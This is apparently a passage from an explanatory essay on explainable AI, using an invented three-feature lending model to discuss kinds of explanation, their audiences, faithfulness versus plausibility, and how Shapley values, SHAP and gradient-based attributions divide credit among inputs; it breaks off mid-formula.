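# Explaining how machine-learning systems get from inputs to outputs, for affected persons and expert users

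## What is being explained, and to whom

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. The need is clearest when such a system plays a part in a decision about someone. A bank may refuse a loan because of a computed score, and a clinic may tell a patient that a program puts her at high risk of a disease. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing how explanations come about, starts from these two cases and observes that people in that position are not satisfied with the result alone, but also want to know why it came out that way, whether it was fair, and what they could change. Researchers have built many techniques in response, but these answer different questions, and what someone wants to know depends on whether they are a loan applicant, a doctor or a programmer.

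### Models, features and thresholds

In machine learning, a model is a rule for turning facts about a case into a prediction. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, writes in *Explaining decisions made with AI* that developers create an algorithm that uses data to model some aspect of the world, then apply the model to new data. Each input the model uses, such as an applicant's income or the value of one pixel in a scan, is a feature, and the resulting prediction is the output. During training, a computer works through past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions come close to those outcomes. For a lender, the past cases would be old loans, each with the borrower's features and a record of whether they repaid.

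Many models return a number where the organisation needs a yes or a no, so it needs a cut-off, called the decision threshold. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a human chooses this value, not model training. In an example from Google's course page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a spam filter scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. An applicant's refusal may therefore depend on both the model and the person who chose the threshold.

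### A small lender

The following lender is invented, and small enough to check by hand. It looks at three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether she has a steady income, whether she has missed a payment, and whether she has recently moved house. The model is

score = 50 + 20 × (steady income) − 10 × (missed payment) − 30 × (missed payment and recent move together)

where each bracket counts as 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. The lender approves at 60 or more. One applicant has a steady income, a missed payment and a recent move. Her score is 50 + 20 − 10 − 30 = 30, and the lender refuses her.

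Three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of applicant:

| Steady income | Missed payment | Recent move | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | 70 | approve |
| yes | no | yes | 70 | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 60 | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 30 | refuse (the applicant above) |
| no | no | no | 50 | refuse |
| no | no | yes | 50 | refuse |
| no | yes | no | 40 | refuse |
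| no | yes | yes | 10 | refuse |

A recent move lowers the score only if the applicant has also missed a payment. The formula then subtracts the 30 points for the two facts together, with no indication of how to divide them. The words "60 or more" also matter, because an applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and no recent move scores exactly 60. Google points out that software differs on ties, and that Keras, a library for building models, predicts the negative class when the score equals the threshold. A lender that followed that convention would turn this applicant away.

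In a real system, training would have produced the numbers 50, 20, 10 and 30, but a manager would still have chosen the 60. Real credit models can also use far more features, which would make the whole table too large to print.

### Four things an explanation may give

EU consumer-credit law entitles borrowers to an explanation of the "logic" of an automated credit assessment, but it is unclear what that word covers. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) lists what a lender could disclose, from the bare fact that an AI system was involved, through the input data and their effect on the result, to a full set of mathematical formulae. Górski thinks all of this is insufficient unless the lender adds a justification. The possible explanations fall into four kinds, according to the question each answers: the record of inputs and output, the influence of each input,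 the steps of the computation, and the reasons that would justify the decision.

The record shows what information went in and what came out. The applicant's record lists a steady income, a missed payment, a recent move, a score of 30 and a refusal. This input-output description doesn't explain the reasoning in between, but she can check it, and if she has not moved, she has found a mistake worth 30 points. Sometimes the list of inputs alone is enough to change a reader's mind. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe a teacher-evaluation system whose verdict on one teacher changed dramatically from one year to the next. The system relied only on students' test scores. If the school's administrators had known that, they could have trusted it less.

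An account of influence answers a different question, which is how much each fact counted. It may cover the model's behaviour in general (a global explanation) or one decision (a local explanation), and the two can differ. In Górski's example, a model gives income half of the weight overall, yet in a particular case the credit history may have been decisive. The same problem arises with the small lender, where telling the refused applicant that a steady income is worth 20 points correctly describes the scoring but explains very little about her refusal.

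The steps of the computation explain how the system got from these inputs to this output. Here, the system starts at 50, adds 20 for the income, subtracts 10 for the missed payment, subtracts another 30 because the missed payment and the move occur together, and compares the result, 30, with 60. Anyone who has the steps can rerun them on other facts to find out which changes would have led to approval. A large neural network, a model made of many layers of arithmetic, also has such steps, but they are hard for a person to follow.

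None of this shows whether the lender was right to refuse the applicant. That would take a justification, including a reason why moving house should take 30 points from someone who has missed a payment. The reason has to come from outside the model, perhaps from evidence that such borrowers default more often, together with a legal rule that lets the lender use that fact. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes justification from explanation on the ground that a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good, and need not describe how anyone actually reached it. Yeung and Weller's *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?* (2018) lists several conditions for legal justification: the decision-maker had the authority to decide, no forbidden factor played a part, and the decision falls within acceptable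 bounds. Officials must also have followed the required procedure. Yeung and Weller conclude that an explanation is necessary, but not sufficient, to show that these conditions are met.

Writers disagree about how far a justification depends on the other three. Górski argues that lenders should justify decisions as judges do. The parties to a case get the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, and nobody expects a record of the judge's neural activity or stray thoughts during the hearing. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), by contrast, treats an explanation, meaning the main factors that led to the decision, as one part of any justification. This seems the safer view for scoring models, because a well-argued letter written after the decision cannot establish that no forbidden factor played a part. Górski himself warns that seemingly neutral data can carry race or gender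 into a credit score, and somebody has to examine the inputs and their influence to find that out.

### Who receives the explanation

An affected person is someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of a system's output. She usually has no training in machine learning. Yeung and Weller say she may want to know how and why that particular decision was made, so that she can judge whether it was accurate and fair and look for grounds to contest it. She may also want information she can act on. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach suggest that a person refused a loan may prefer to know what change would have led to approval, and that this would be less useful to a data scientist looking for a fault.

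Expert users work with the output professionally. A domain expert, such as a doctor or a loan officer, has to decide in each case whether to follow the system's advice. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a workshop where 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers discussed such needs. One participant from healthcare said that clinicians must know how a diagnostic model fails before they will feel comfortable overruling it. Another wanted the model's confidence shown with each suggestion, because some diseases are much better understood than others. A technical expert, such as a data scientist, wants to know whether the model works and where it goes wrong. At one participant's organisation, language models had confused Paris Hilton, the Hilton hotels and the city of Paris, and the data scientists had no procedure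 for finding and correcting such confusions.

The same prediction may have to be explained to all of these readers. In medicine, according to *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), clinicians typically want to inspect each feature's contribution, while patients need accessible wording that does not alarm them. In practice, explanations have mostly served the people who build the systems. Bhatt and colleagues found in 2020 that developers were using the available techniques to debug their models and that little of the research had reached anyone else. Górski still makes a similar complaint about banks.

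As Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) explain, "expert" and "lay" are poor labels for these people because they place everyone on a single line from ignorance to mastery, when a person can know a great deal about one thing and nothing about another. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* instead distinguishes formal knowledge (the theory in textbooks), instrumental knowledge (skill with the tools) and personal knowledge (what someone has lived through). Any of these may concern machine learning, the domain that the data come from, or the wider setting, which the paper calls the milieu. A loan officer may have spent decades in credit without ever training a model, while a data scientist at the same lender may never have met a borrower. The applicant may know neither trade but know that people on her street move often because the leases are short, which is directly relevant to a rule that penalises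 moving.

Suresh and colleagues would call an explanation of a loan decision incomplete if it left out the setting, such as redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, or the trouble former prisoners have finding work. Existing research had paid less attention to this sort of knowledge. Of the 58 papers they coded, 23 described people with practical skill in machine learning, and 12 described people with personal knowledge of the domain, such as patients and clients.

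They also separate what people know from what they need. Lawyers, judges and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the person it concerns. People who experience a model's errors directly may be better placed than its developers to notice them. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) keeps four role labels (developers, validators, operators and subjects) but asks designers to also consider each person's domain knowledge, technical knowledge and goals. The labels are harmless when used this way, but they cause problems when a designer assumes how much someone knows from their job title.

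The affected person may have help reading the explanation. Yeung and Weller note that one kind of explanation might suit her and another might suit an expert or a trusted fiduciary, someone with a duty to act in her interest. They borrow the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's test of a good explanation, which is whether its addressees could understand it with the effort one can reasonably expect of them, given who they are. A university-level account of laser radiation is still an explanation when a teacher reads it to primary-school children, but it is a bad one for them.

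Whether the end user has expert help matters for Górski's claim that formulae and numerical weights are of no use to her. An applicant on her own might make nothing of the lender's formula, while a debt adviser could use it to work out her position in a few minutes. But not everyone has an adviser. Participants in the workshop that Bhatt and colleagues describe considered a tool that explains refusals to people applying for flats. They expected brokers and applicants who know the system to use it to improve their next application, while already disadvantaged applicants would stay stuck in a cycle of rejection.

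### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince an affected person or an expert user without accurately reflecting how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

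If the lender wrote to the refused applicant, "You missed a payment, and we do not lend to people who miss payments," she would probably believe it. The letter would be plausible but unfaithful, because an applicant with a steady income, a missed payment and no recent move gets the loan. In a faithful letter, the lender would tell her that the missed payment took 10 points off her score and that the combination of the missed payment and the move took off another 30. She might well find this harder to accept, because she cannot see why moving house matters.

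Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about readers who mistake a convincing explanation for the model's actual reasoning and then act on it, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Even a factually accurate explanation can mislead in this way because, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out, it may give correct grounds for an answer that the model reached differently.

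Readers cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful to how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not have needed it. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for each answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that the tests rest on different assumptions and may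 capture different aspects of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model does. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given range of cases. For example, the rule in the lender's misleading letter matches the real decision for three of the four kinds of applicant who have missed a payment, but not for the fourth.

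## Why inputs and outputs do not show the reasoning between them

The refused applicant might try to work out the lender's rule from its decisions about her and people she knows. She would face the same difficulties as anyone who studies a large machine-learning system from outside, and examining its internal workings would remove only some of them.

### Many rules fit the same record

Suppose a loan applicant knows only that she has a steady income, a missed payment and a recent move, and that the lender refused her. Those three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of applicant, and the lender can approve or refuse each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of decisions. Half of them, 128, refuse applicants like her. Each time she learns the result for another kind of applicant, the number halves again. After three such results, 16 possibilities remain.

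Even all eight decisions would not give her the rule. Imagine a competitor that uses a simple tally:

tally = 2 × (steady income) − (missed payment) − (recent move)

The tally approves applicants who score 1 or more, and it approves and refuses exactly the same people as the lender's formula. But in the tally a recent move always counts against an applicant, while in the lender's formula it counts against her only if she has also missed a payment. She therefore cannot learn from even a complete list of the lender's approvals and refusals whether moving house by itself counts against applicants. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory.

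Scores would rule out the tally, because the lender gives 70 points to an applicant with a steady income and no missed payment whether or not she has moved. Other ambiguities would remain. A program could take off 40 points for a missed payment and give 30 of them back if the applicant has not moved. All eight scores would stay the same, but the program would reward people for not moving, whereas the lender's formula penalises them for moving. Two different rules can even receive identical feature attributions, which are numbers for each feature's share in an output.

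In realistic systems, the record also omits most possible inputs. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion kinds of applicant, so a lender with a million past loans has seen fewer than one in a thousand of them. An auditor who can submit invented applicants can fill some of these gaps. But the computer scientist Kroll (2018) writes in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that, although audits can often show that a system is causing harm or behaving unexpectedly, for technical reasons they are never guaranteed to uncover its mechanism.

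### Numbers without names

Looking inside the program worked well for some older systems. MYCIN, an expert system built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying several hundred if-then rules that its developers had written by hand with the help of specialists. A doctor could ask how it had reached a conclusion, and the program would print the rules it had used. Robbins (2019) argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that hand-written rules in general are explicable from the start, because the code contains the reasons for each result. They become opaque only if an organisation hides them.

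Training instead produces numbers, most of which do not stand for anything that a doctor or loan officer has a word for. *Explaining machine learning decisions*, by the philosopher Zerilli, describes a neural network, tiny by current standards, that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. It takes in 80 facts about each person and passes them through three layers of 10, 40 and 4 units before it gives a result. If every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, and a single unit gives the result, the network contains 1,364 connection weights. The 20 in the lender's formula is the value given to a steady income, but a weight between two units in the middle of the network has no such description. It contributes to the result for every offender, and its effect depends on the other weights.

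Anyone who has the file can read all of these numbers. Zerilli borrows the phrase "mathematical glass box" for this situation, in which a person can check each calculation without learning what the parts contribute to the decision. Studying the individual numbers for longer might not help. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, compares the problem with fluid dynamics, where scientists model a flowing liquid without following its particles. Single weights may likewise be too fine a level of detail, and researchers who try to understand a network's internal computation look for larger patterns in it.

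Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that people cannot inspect them in practice. Their minimum test of understanding is whether a person can run the model in her head and say what it would do with given inputs. Four properties make this easier:

- linearity: a change in an input always has the same effect on the output
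- monotonicity: raising an input always pushes the output in the same direction
- continuity: small changes in an input do not cause sudden jumps
- low dimensionality: there are few inputs to keep in mind

The small lender's model is not linear, since a move lowers the score by either 0 or 30 points and the decision switches at a score of 60. But it has only three inputs, and each always pushes the score in the same direction. The applicant can therefore work through it in her head, which she could not do with the network for predicting reoffending.

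### Patterns without reasons

Even a model that someone can run in her head may contain rules that make no sense to her. Training keeps whatever patterns improve the predictions, whether or not anyone can explain them. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The company's chief analytics officer thought that installing one showed an informed consumer who makes active choices. He may be right, but we cannot tell from the correlation alone.

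Kroll thinks a credit model could easily learn that well-dressed borrowers repay more often, because the quality of people's clothes correlates with their income. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower could dress up for the loan application. Kroll would expect the lender to catch and reject such a model before using it.

Selbst and Barocas doubt that limiting a model to causes, rather than correlations, would give people rules they recognise. What someone does on a given day may depend on mood, sleep and food as well as on rational choice, and a careful experiment can find causes as odd as any correlation. A causal model might therefore predict more reliably but still be hard to understand.

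### What expertise removes

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) separates three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy, the reader's lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the way these systems compute and the scale at which people reason. Selbst and Barocas, who adapt her classification, point out that secrecy and lack of skill are not unique to machine learning. Companies kept their decision procedures secret long before they used machine learning, to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming the procedures.

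Expertise can remove only the lack of skill, and a domain expert such as a radiologist may still be unable to read a model's code. Secrecy may affect a hospital's own data scientist as much as the patient if the vendor will not share the model. The mismatch of scale affects everyone, because a large network has too many interacting parts for even its developers to follow, regardless of their training in computer science.

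A doctor's or loan officer's knowledge is more useful for spotting strange patterns. In a case that Selbst and Barocas retell, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model trained on pneumonia patients associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knew a little about the two diseases could see something was wrong. Patients with asthma had in fact done better, because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster and more focused treatment. A hospital that took asthma as a sign of low risk would have put these patients in danger.

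The asthma case was easy, however. Selbst and Barocas ask what the doctors would have done if the model had linked survival to skin cancer. They would have had no explanation for the pattern and no good grounds for either keeping or discarding it.

### A visible rule that still makes no sense

Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive rather than counterintuitive, because a rule need not contradict what people expect. They may simply be unable to reason about it from experience. Selbst and Barocas argue that law and computer science have concentrated on inscrutability, as if people could judge the fairness of any model they could read. Readability is necessary, since no one can have an intuition about a model that resists all inspection, but it is not enough for people to judge whether the model is fair.

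With the lender's model, for example, the applicant can read exactly how she lost 30 points and still not know why a recent move should matter only after a missed payment. A credit officer might tell her that borrowers who fall behind and then move are hard to trace. A debt adviser might say that the cost of moving probably caused the missed payment, so she is a better risk than someone who missed one for no apparent reason. Both explanations sound plausible, but the adviser's implies that the move should add points rather than deduct them, and she cannot tell from the formula which explanation is right.

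People are good at inventing plausible explanations, so intuition is an unreliable way to judge them. In one well-known example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The usual explanation is that photographers find wolves in snowy places. While writing about this case, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow until they looked it up. They concluded that the explanation would have been just as convincing if the huskies had been in the snow instead.

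One proposed remedy is to require developers to document how they made the model. The documents should record the organisation's goals and constraints, how these shaped the choice of data and features, and how staff use the output to make decisions. Much of this cannot be learned from the model alone. For example, a lender that wants to avoid defaults will train its model to predict something different from a lender that wants the highest profit per customer. One lender may reject everyone whose predicted chance of default exceeds 50 percent, while a credit union that knows its members may send everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer.

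Selbst and Barocas illustrate the difference with an imagined lawsuit. A lender uses social media data that predict default well, though nobody can say why, and the model turns out to disadvantage black applicants. In court, the engineer can only say that the data show a relationship. If the law accepted only intuitive links, the lender would then lose. With documentation, the engineer could show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data and that including them had reduced the disadvantage. The court might still find against the lender, but it would have relevant evidence to consider.

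For the small lender, the file would show how many past borrowers had both missed a payment and moved, whether anyone had tried the model without the 30-point deduction, and who chose 60 as the threshold. If the deduction rested on eleven old loans, the applicant would have a good argument that she could never have found in the formula. The file might not explain why such borrowers default, and Selbst and Barocas admit that some models will remain strange and hard to judge even with good records. The remedy also depends on someone being able to read the records. Selbst and Barocas suggest either publishing them or keeping them private until a lawsuit or an audit requires them, but an applicant is unlikely to start a lawsuit or an audit on her own.

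### What people accept as a reason

People rarely want a full explanation of a decision. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reviews research on everyday explanation from philosophy, psychology and social science, and Sarkar summarises the main results. People's explanations are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than another. They select one or two causes from a list that may be endless, and their selection is biased. They find causes more satisfying than statistical likelihoods. Explanation is also social, as speakers adapt it to what the listener already seems to believe.

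The right answer depends on the comparison the person has in mind. If the refused applicant asks why the lender turned her down but approved her brother, who also has a steady income and a missed payment, the reason is her move. If she compares herself with an approved colleague who has a steady income and has also just moved, the reason is her missed payment. The lender's calculation is the same in both cases, so a lender that names only one cause in its letter is guessing which comparison she has in mind. Sarkar gives the example of a mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert. "Because I was hungry" would be true, but she wants a justification for taking more than his share. The boy understands this without being told, whereas a computer would need some way to identify what kind of answer she wants.

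Machine-learning models are also poorly suited to providing the causal explanations people prefer. The lender can truthfully say that people who had missed a payment and moved often failed to repay. But that is a statistic about other people, and the applicant may reasonably feel that it explains nothing about her.

Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a related distinction between describing a mechanism and conveying what its output means. A car's check-engine light may come on because the car's program has detected an irregular flow of fuel, but to the driver it means that she should take the car to a mechanic. Broniatowski calls the first kind of account an "explanation" and the second an "interpretation", although many computer scientists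 use the two words interchangeably. He argues from research in psychology that people mostly base decisions on a simple gist, such as "essentially no chance of rain", and that detailed mechanisms mainly suit technical staff who have to find faults.

This fits the needs of applicants and data scientists fairly well, but a gist is easy to get wrong. "We refuse people while they have both a missed payment and a recent move on file" is a fair summary of the applicant's case. "Your circumstances are too unstable" would probably seem more meaningful to her, but it adds a claim about her life that is not in the model. Like the lender's misleading letter about the missed payment, it would be plausible but unfaithful.

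### Objections to the demand for explanations

Kroll thinks that calling machines inscrutable excuses their owners too easily. People chose the system's purpose and judged it fit for use, and responsible organisations record both decisions, along with specifications and tests. Aviation systems are complex too, yet their makers can give strong guarantees of safety. Kroll calls it malpractice when a firm simply applies a learning method to whatever data it has and then cannot account for the result. Outsiders can also learn a great deal by measuring results. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail decisions, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

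This is a strong argument against accepting inscrutability as an excuse, and it leads in practice to something close to the documentation that Selbst and Barocas recommend. It is less useful to individuals. ProPublica's comparison revealed a pattern across thousands of people, but it could not show any arrestee why he had received his own score. Kroll does not claim otherwise, and he rejects an individual right to explanation as a remedy for opacity, partly because it would miss unfairness between groups. He also concedes that information about a system's design generally fails to reach the people who need it for a review.

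Zerilli points out that people are opaque too, as Górski does about judges. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents expect to hear the two or three reasons that decided the vote, and they judge the decision by those. Since machines are now taking over decisions from officials, he sees no reason to hold them to a radically higher standard. In his view, even an explanation that does not match the system's internal computation will often be good enough if it is brief, names something like the beliefs and goals behind the decision, and lets people predict what the system will do in other cases.

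The tally from the lending example earlier in this section is a hard case for this view. It is short, it predicts every approval and refusal correctly, and it could go into a letter as the lender's reasons. But a regulator who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the lender marks down everyone who moves. Zerilli considers a similar case, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history. He calls the explanation somewhat misleading, but valuable if it predicts the scores. That seems too generous when the reader wants to know whether a decision was lawful, because using race and using criminal history are legally different.

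Some of Zerilli's evidence proves less than he thinks. He cites Dressel and Farid's work on a risk tool with 137 variables and says that age and the number of previous convictions were enough to predict the tool's behaviour. But Dressel and Farid showed that those two facts predict reoffending about as accurately as the tool does, and two equally accurate models can still disagree about particular people. Zerilli agrees with Selbst and Barocas that when a system relies on strange correlations, even a detailed account of it may leave a reviewer unable to say whether a decision was justified.

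Robbins argues that explanations should be demanded for certain kinds of decisions, not for a kind of technology. A refused loan needs an explanation whether a person or a machine refused it, but a move in the board game Go does not. He would judge software that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest by its accuracy, without asking for an explanation. By his figures, it is right 93 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for human operators, and is about 30 seconds faster.

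He then argues that explainable machine learning is pointless for decisions that do need reasons. To check an explanation, somebody must already know which considerations are acceptable, and Robbins says the lender could then write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. He overlooks that someone can know which facts may count without knowing how much they should count. A loan officer may be confident that missed payments are relevant and that race is not, but have no idea whether a missed payment should lower a score by 10 points or 25. Training can supply that number, and she can still check that the model uses nothing forbidden. Robbins's argument is stronger for a rule like the 30-point deduction, where she cannot tell whether the consideration is acceptable. He would have researchers investigate such a pattern and write it into a conventional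 program only after confirming it.

Sarkar doubts that explanations can keep up with growing models. People can take in only so much, so explanations must stay roughly the same size as models grow, leaving out more and more of what happened inside. Inspecting the training data is also impractical. He estimates that one person working eight hours a day would need more than 40 years to check the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard research collection. He expects demand for explanations to exceed supply, but he is fairly calm about this because most uses of AI are mundane and people already manage with short, imperfect explanations from each other.

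A model's size is a poor guide to how much a short explanation leaves out. A network with a billion weights could be trained to reproduce the small lender's eight decisions, and one sentence would still cover them all: the lender approves anyone with a steady income unless they have both missed a payment and recently moved. That sentence fully describes whom the network approves, even though it leaves out nearly all of the network's arithmetic. For a real credit model with hundreds of features, nobody can know beforehand whether such a sentence exists, so a lender that offers one has to test it against the model's decisions.

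## Scoring how much each input counted

A feature attribution has to split the small lender's joint 30-point deduction into one number for the missed payment and another for the recent move. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to calculate such numbers. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many of the disagreements between these methods to assumptions that users rarely see.

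### Dividing the points

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out a way for players who earn a sum together to divide it. For a model, the players are the features, such as facts about a person, and the sum is the output, such as a score. The method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, repeats this for every possible order, and averages each feature's changes.

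An applicant with none of the lender's three facts scores 50. Adding a steady income raises the score by 20 points, whatever the order. Adding a missed payment lowers it by 10 points if the move has not yet been added and by 40 if it has, because the two together trigger the 30-point deduction. Adding the move changes nothing before the missed payment is added, but lowers the score by 30 points afterward. Each of these two facts comes first in half of the orders, so the missed payment averages −25 and the move −15. The refused applicant's score therefore breaks down as 50 + 20 − 25 − 15 = 30.

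In symbols, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S is any group of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the score when only the facts in S are present. The exclamation mark means a factorial (3! is 3 × 2 × 1, and 0! is 1). The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the missed payment, the sum has four terms:

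| Facts already in | Score before | Score after | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 40 | −10 | 1/3 |
| steady income | 70 | 60 | −10 | 1/6 |
| recent move | 50 | 10 | −40 | 1/6 |
| steady income and recent move | 70 | 30 | −40 | 1/3 |

The weighted changes add up to −25.

### Two rules with the same attributions

Suppose the lender had used this rule instead:

score = 50 + 20 × (steady income) − 15 × (recent move) − 25 × (missed payment)

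Every fact in this additive rule has a fixed price, so the order makes no difference and the Shapley values are simply +20, −15 and −25. The applicant gets the same score and the same attributions as before. But the two rules treat her very differently if her circumstances change:

| Her situation | Lender's rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| as she is now | 30, refuse | 30, refuse |
| without the move | 60, approve | 45, refuse |
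| without the missed payment | 70, approve | 55, refuse |
| without either | 70, approve | 70, approve |

If the lender sent her the three numbers, she would probably add the 15 points for the move back to her 30, get 45, and conclude that she has two problems to solve. She would be right under the additive rule, but the lender's actual rule requires her to solve only one.

The attributions are correct, but a Shapley value averages a fact's effect over situations that include some very unlike hers, such as having moved without missing a payment. That average may not match what would happen if she changed that one fact in her own file, which is often what the reader wants to know. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and think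 they have explained the model, while the decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened.

### From Shapley values to SHAP

The number of feature groups to score doubles with every added feature, and most models cannot run with inputs missing. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) as a practical way around both problems. SHAP starts from the model's average output over a collection of cases. It defines v(S) as the expected output for a person when only the features in S are known. The SHAP values add up to the difference between the average output and that person's output.

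To save computation, Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the possible groups of features and fits a weighted linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Groups with very few or nearly all of the features get the most weight. LIME, which fits a simple stand-in model around one case, uses the same kind of regression with different weights.

Lundberg and Lee's main argument for Shapley values is a proof of uniqueness. They ask for three properties:

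- local accuracy: the attributions add up to the output
- missingness: an absent feature gets zero
- consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or as much as before, its attribution does not fall

Among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof assumes that someone has already decided what it means for a feature to be absent. None of the properties concerns the effect of changing one fact, which is why both lending rules can have the same Shapley values.

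### Compared with whom?

The calculation for the refused applicant began with somebody who had no steady income, no missed payment and no recent move. That starting point is the baseline, and a different one gives different numbers. It can also be one of the people she compares herself with, such as her brother (a steady income and a missed payment) or her colleague (a steady income and a recent move):

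| Baseline | Baseline score | Steady income | Missed payment | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three facts | 50 | +20 | −25 | −15 |
| steady income only | 70 | 0 | −25 | −15 |
| her brother | 60 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| her colleague | 70 | 0 | −40 | 0 |

All four rows are correct for the lender's rule. The last two also show something the first does not, because each compares her with someone who differs in only one fact. Under the additive rule, they would show −15 and −25. A lender that publishes attributions without naming the baseline therefore leaves out an essential part of the explanation. If it chooses the baseline afterwards, it can also control which fact looks worst.

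An average over many people also raises the problem of how to fill in the features that are supposed to be absent. Another hypothetical lender, whose applicants all have steady incomes, gives each of them 70 points, subtracts 40 for a missed payment and ignores moves. In its files, half the applicants have both missed a payment and moved, and the rest have done neither, so the average score is 50. An applicant who has done both scores 30 and wants to know why that is 20 points below the average.

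If the lender fills in each absent fact at random from its files, regardless of the other facts, the missed payment gets −20 and the move gets 0. If it uses only files that match the facts already known, each gets −10, because anyone who has moved is known to have missed a payment. The move then gets half the blame even though the model doesn't use it. Sarpong and Commey call the random filling marginal and the matched filling conditional, and note that the two agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional method, then offer independence as a simplifying assumption, which turns them into marginal values.

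Marginal filling seems the better choice for anyone who wants to know how the model uses a fact, particularly if the fact is race or a stand-in for it. But it also runs the model on invented people, such as an applicant with a missed payment and no move, a combination this lender has never seen. The model's outputs for these people may be arbitrary, but they are still included in the average.

Averaging can even hide the input that decided the outcome. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives worked examples in which the relevant feature gets a SHAP value of 0 while irrelevant ones get nonzero values. To see how this happens, imagine a lender that gives 60 points to anyone with a guarantor, whether or not they have moved. Without a guarantor, people who have not moved get 90 and people who have moved get 50. If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the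 average score is 65. For an applicant who has a guarantor and has moved, learning of the guarantor first lowers her expected score from 65 to 60, while learning of it after the move raises it from 55 to 60. These changes average to 0, so the guarantor gets a SHAP value of 0, while the move gets −5. Yet the guarantor alone determined her score, and without one she would have scored 50 and been refused.

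*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such SHAP results to the rule for valuing a group of features when the others are absent, rather than to Shapley's formula. It proposes a replacement rule that keeps the Shapley values. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that ordinary choices about how to represent a feature such as age can also change its SHAP value. An auditor who looks for a high value on age as a sign of discrimination would need to know how age was represented.

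### Maps of an image

For a picture, the features are usually pixels, and the attributions form a saliency map, which shows pixels with large attributions in bright colours. Most of these maps use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. For example, if a program that recognises birds produces a score for "junco", the gradient for each pixel measures how much a tiny change in its brightness would raise or lower that score.

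Gradients can miss important pixels. If the classifier is already very sure of the junco, a slight change to its beak may have no effect, though the beak was part of what made the classifier sure. Integrated gradients avoid this by moving gradually from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the actual image x, and adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

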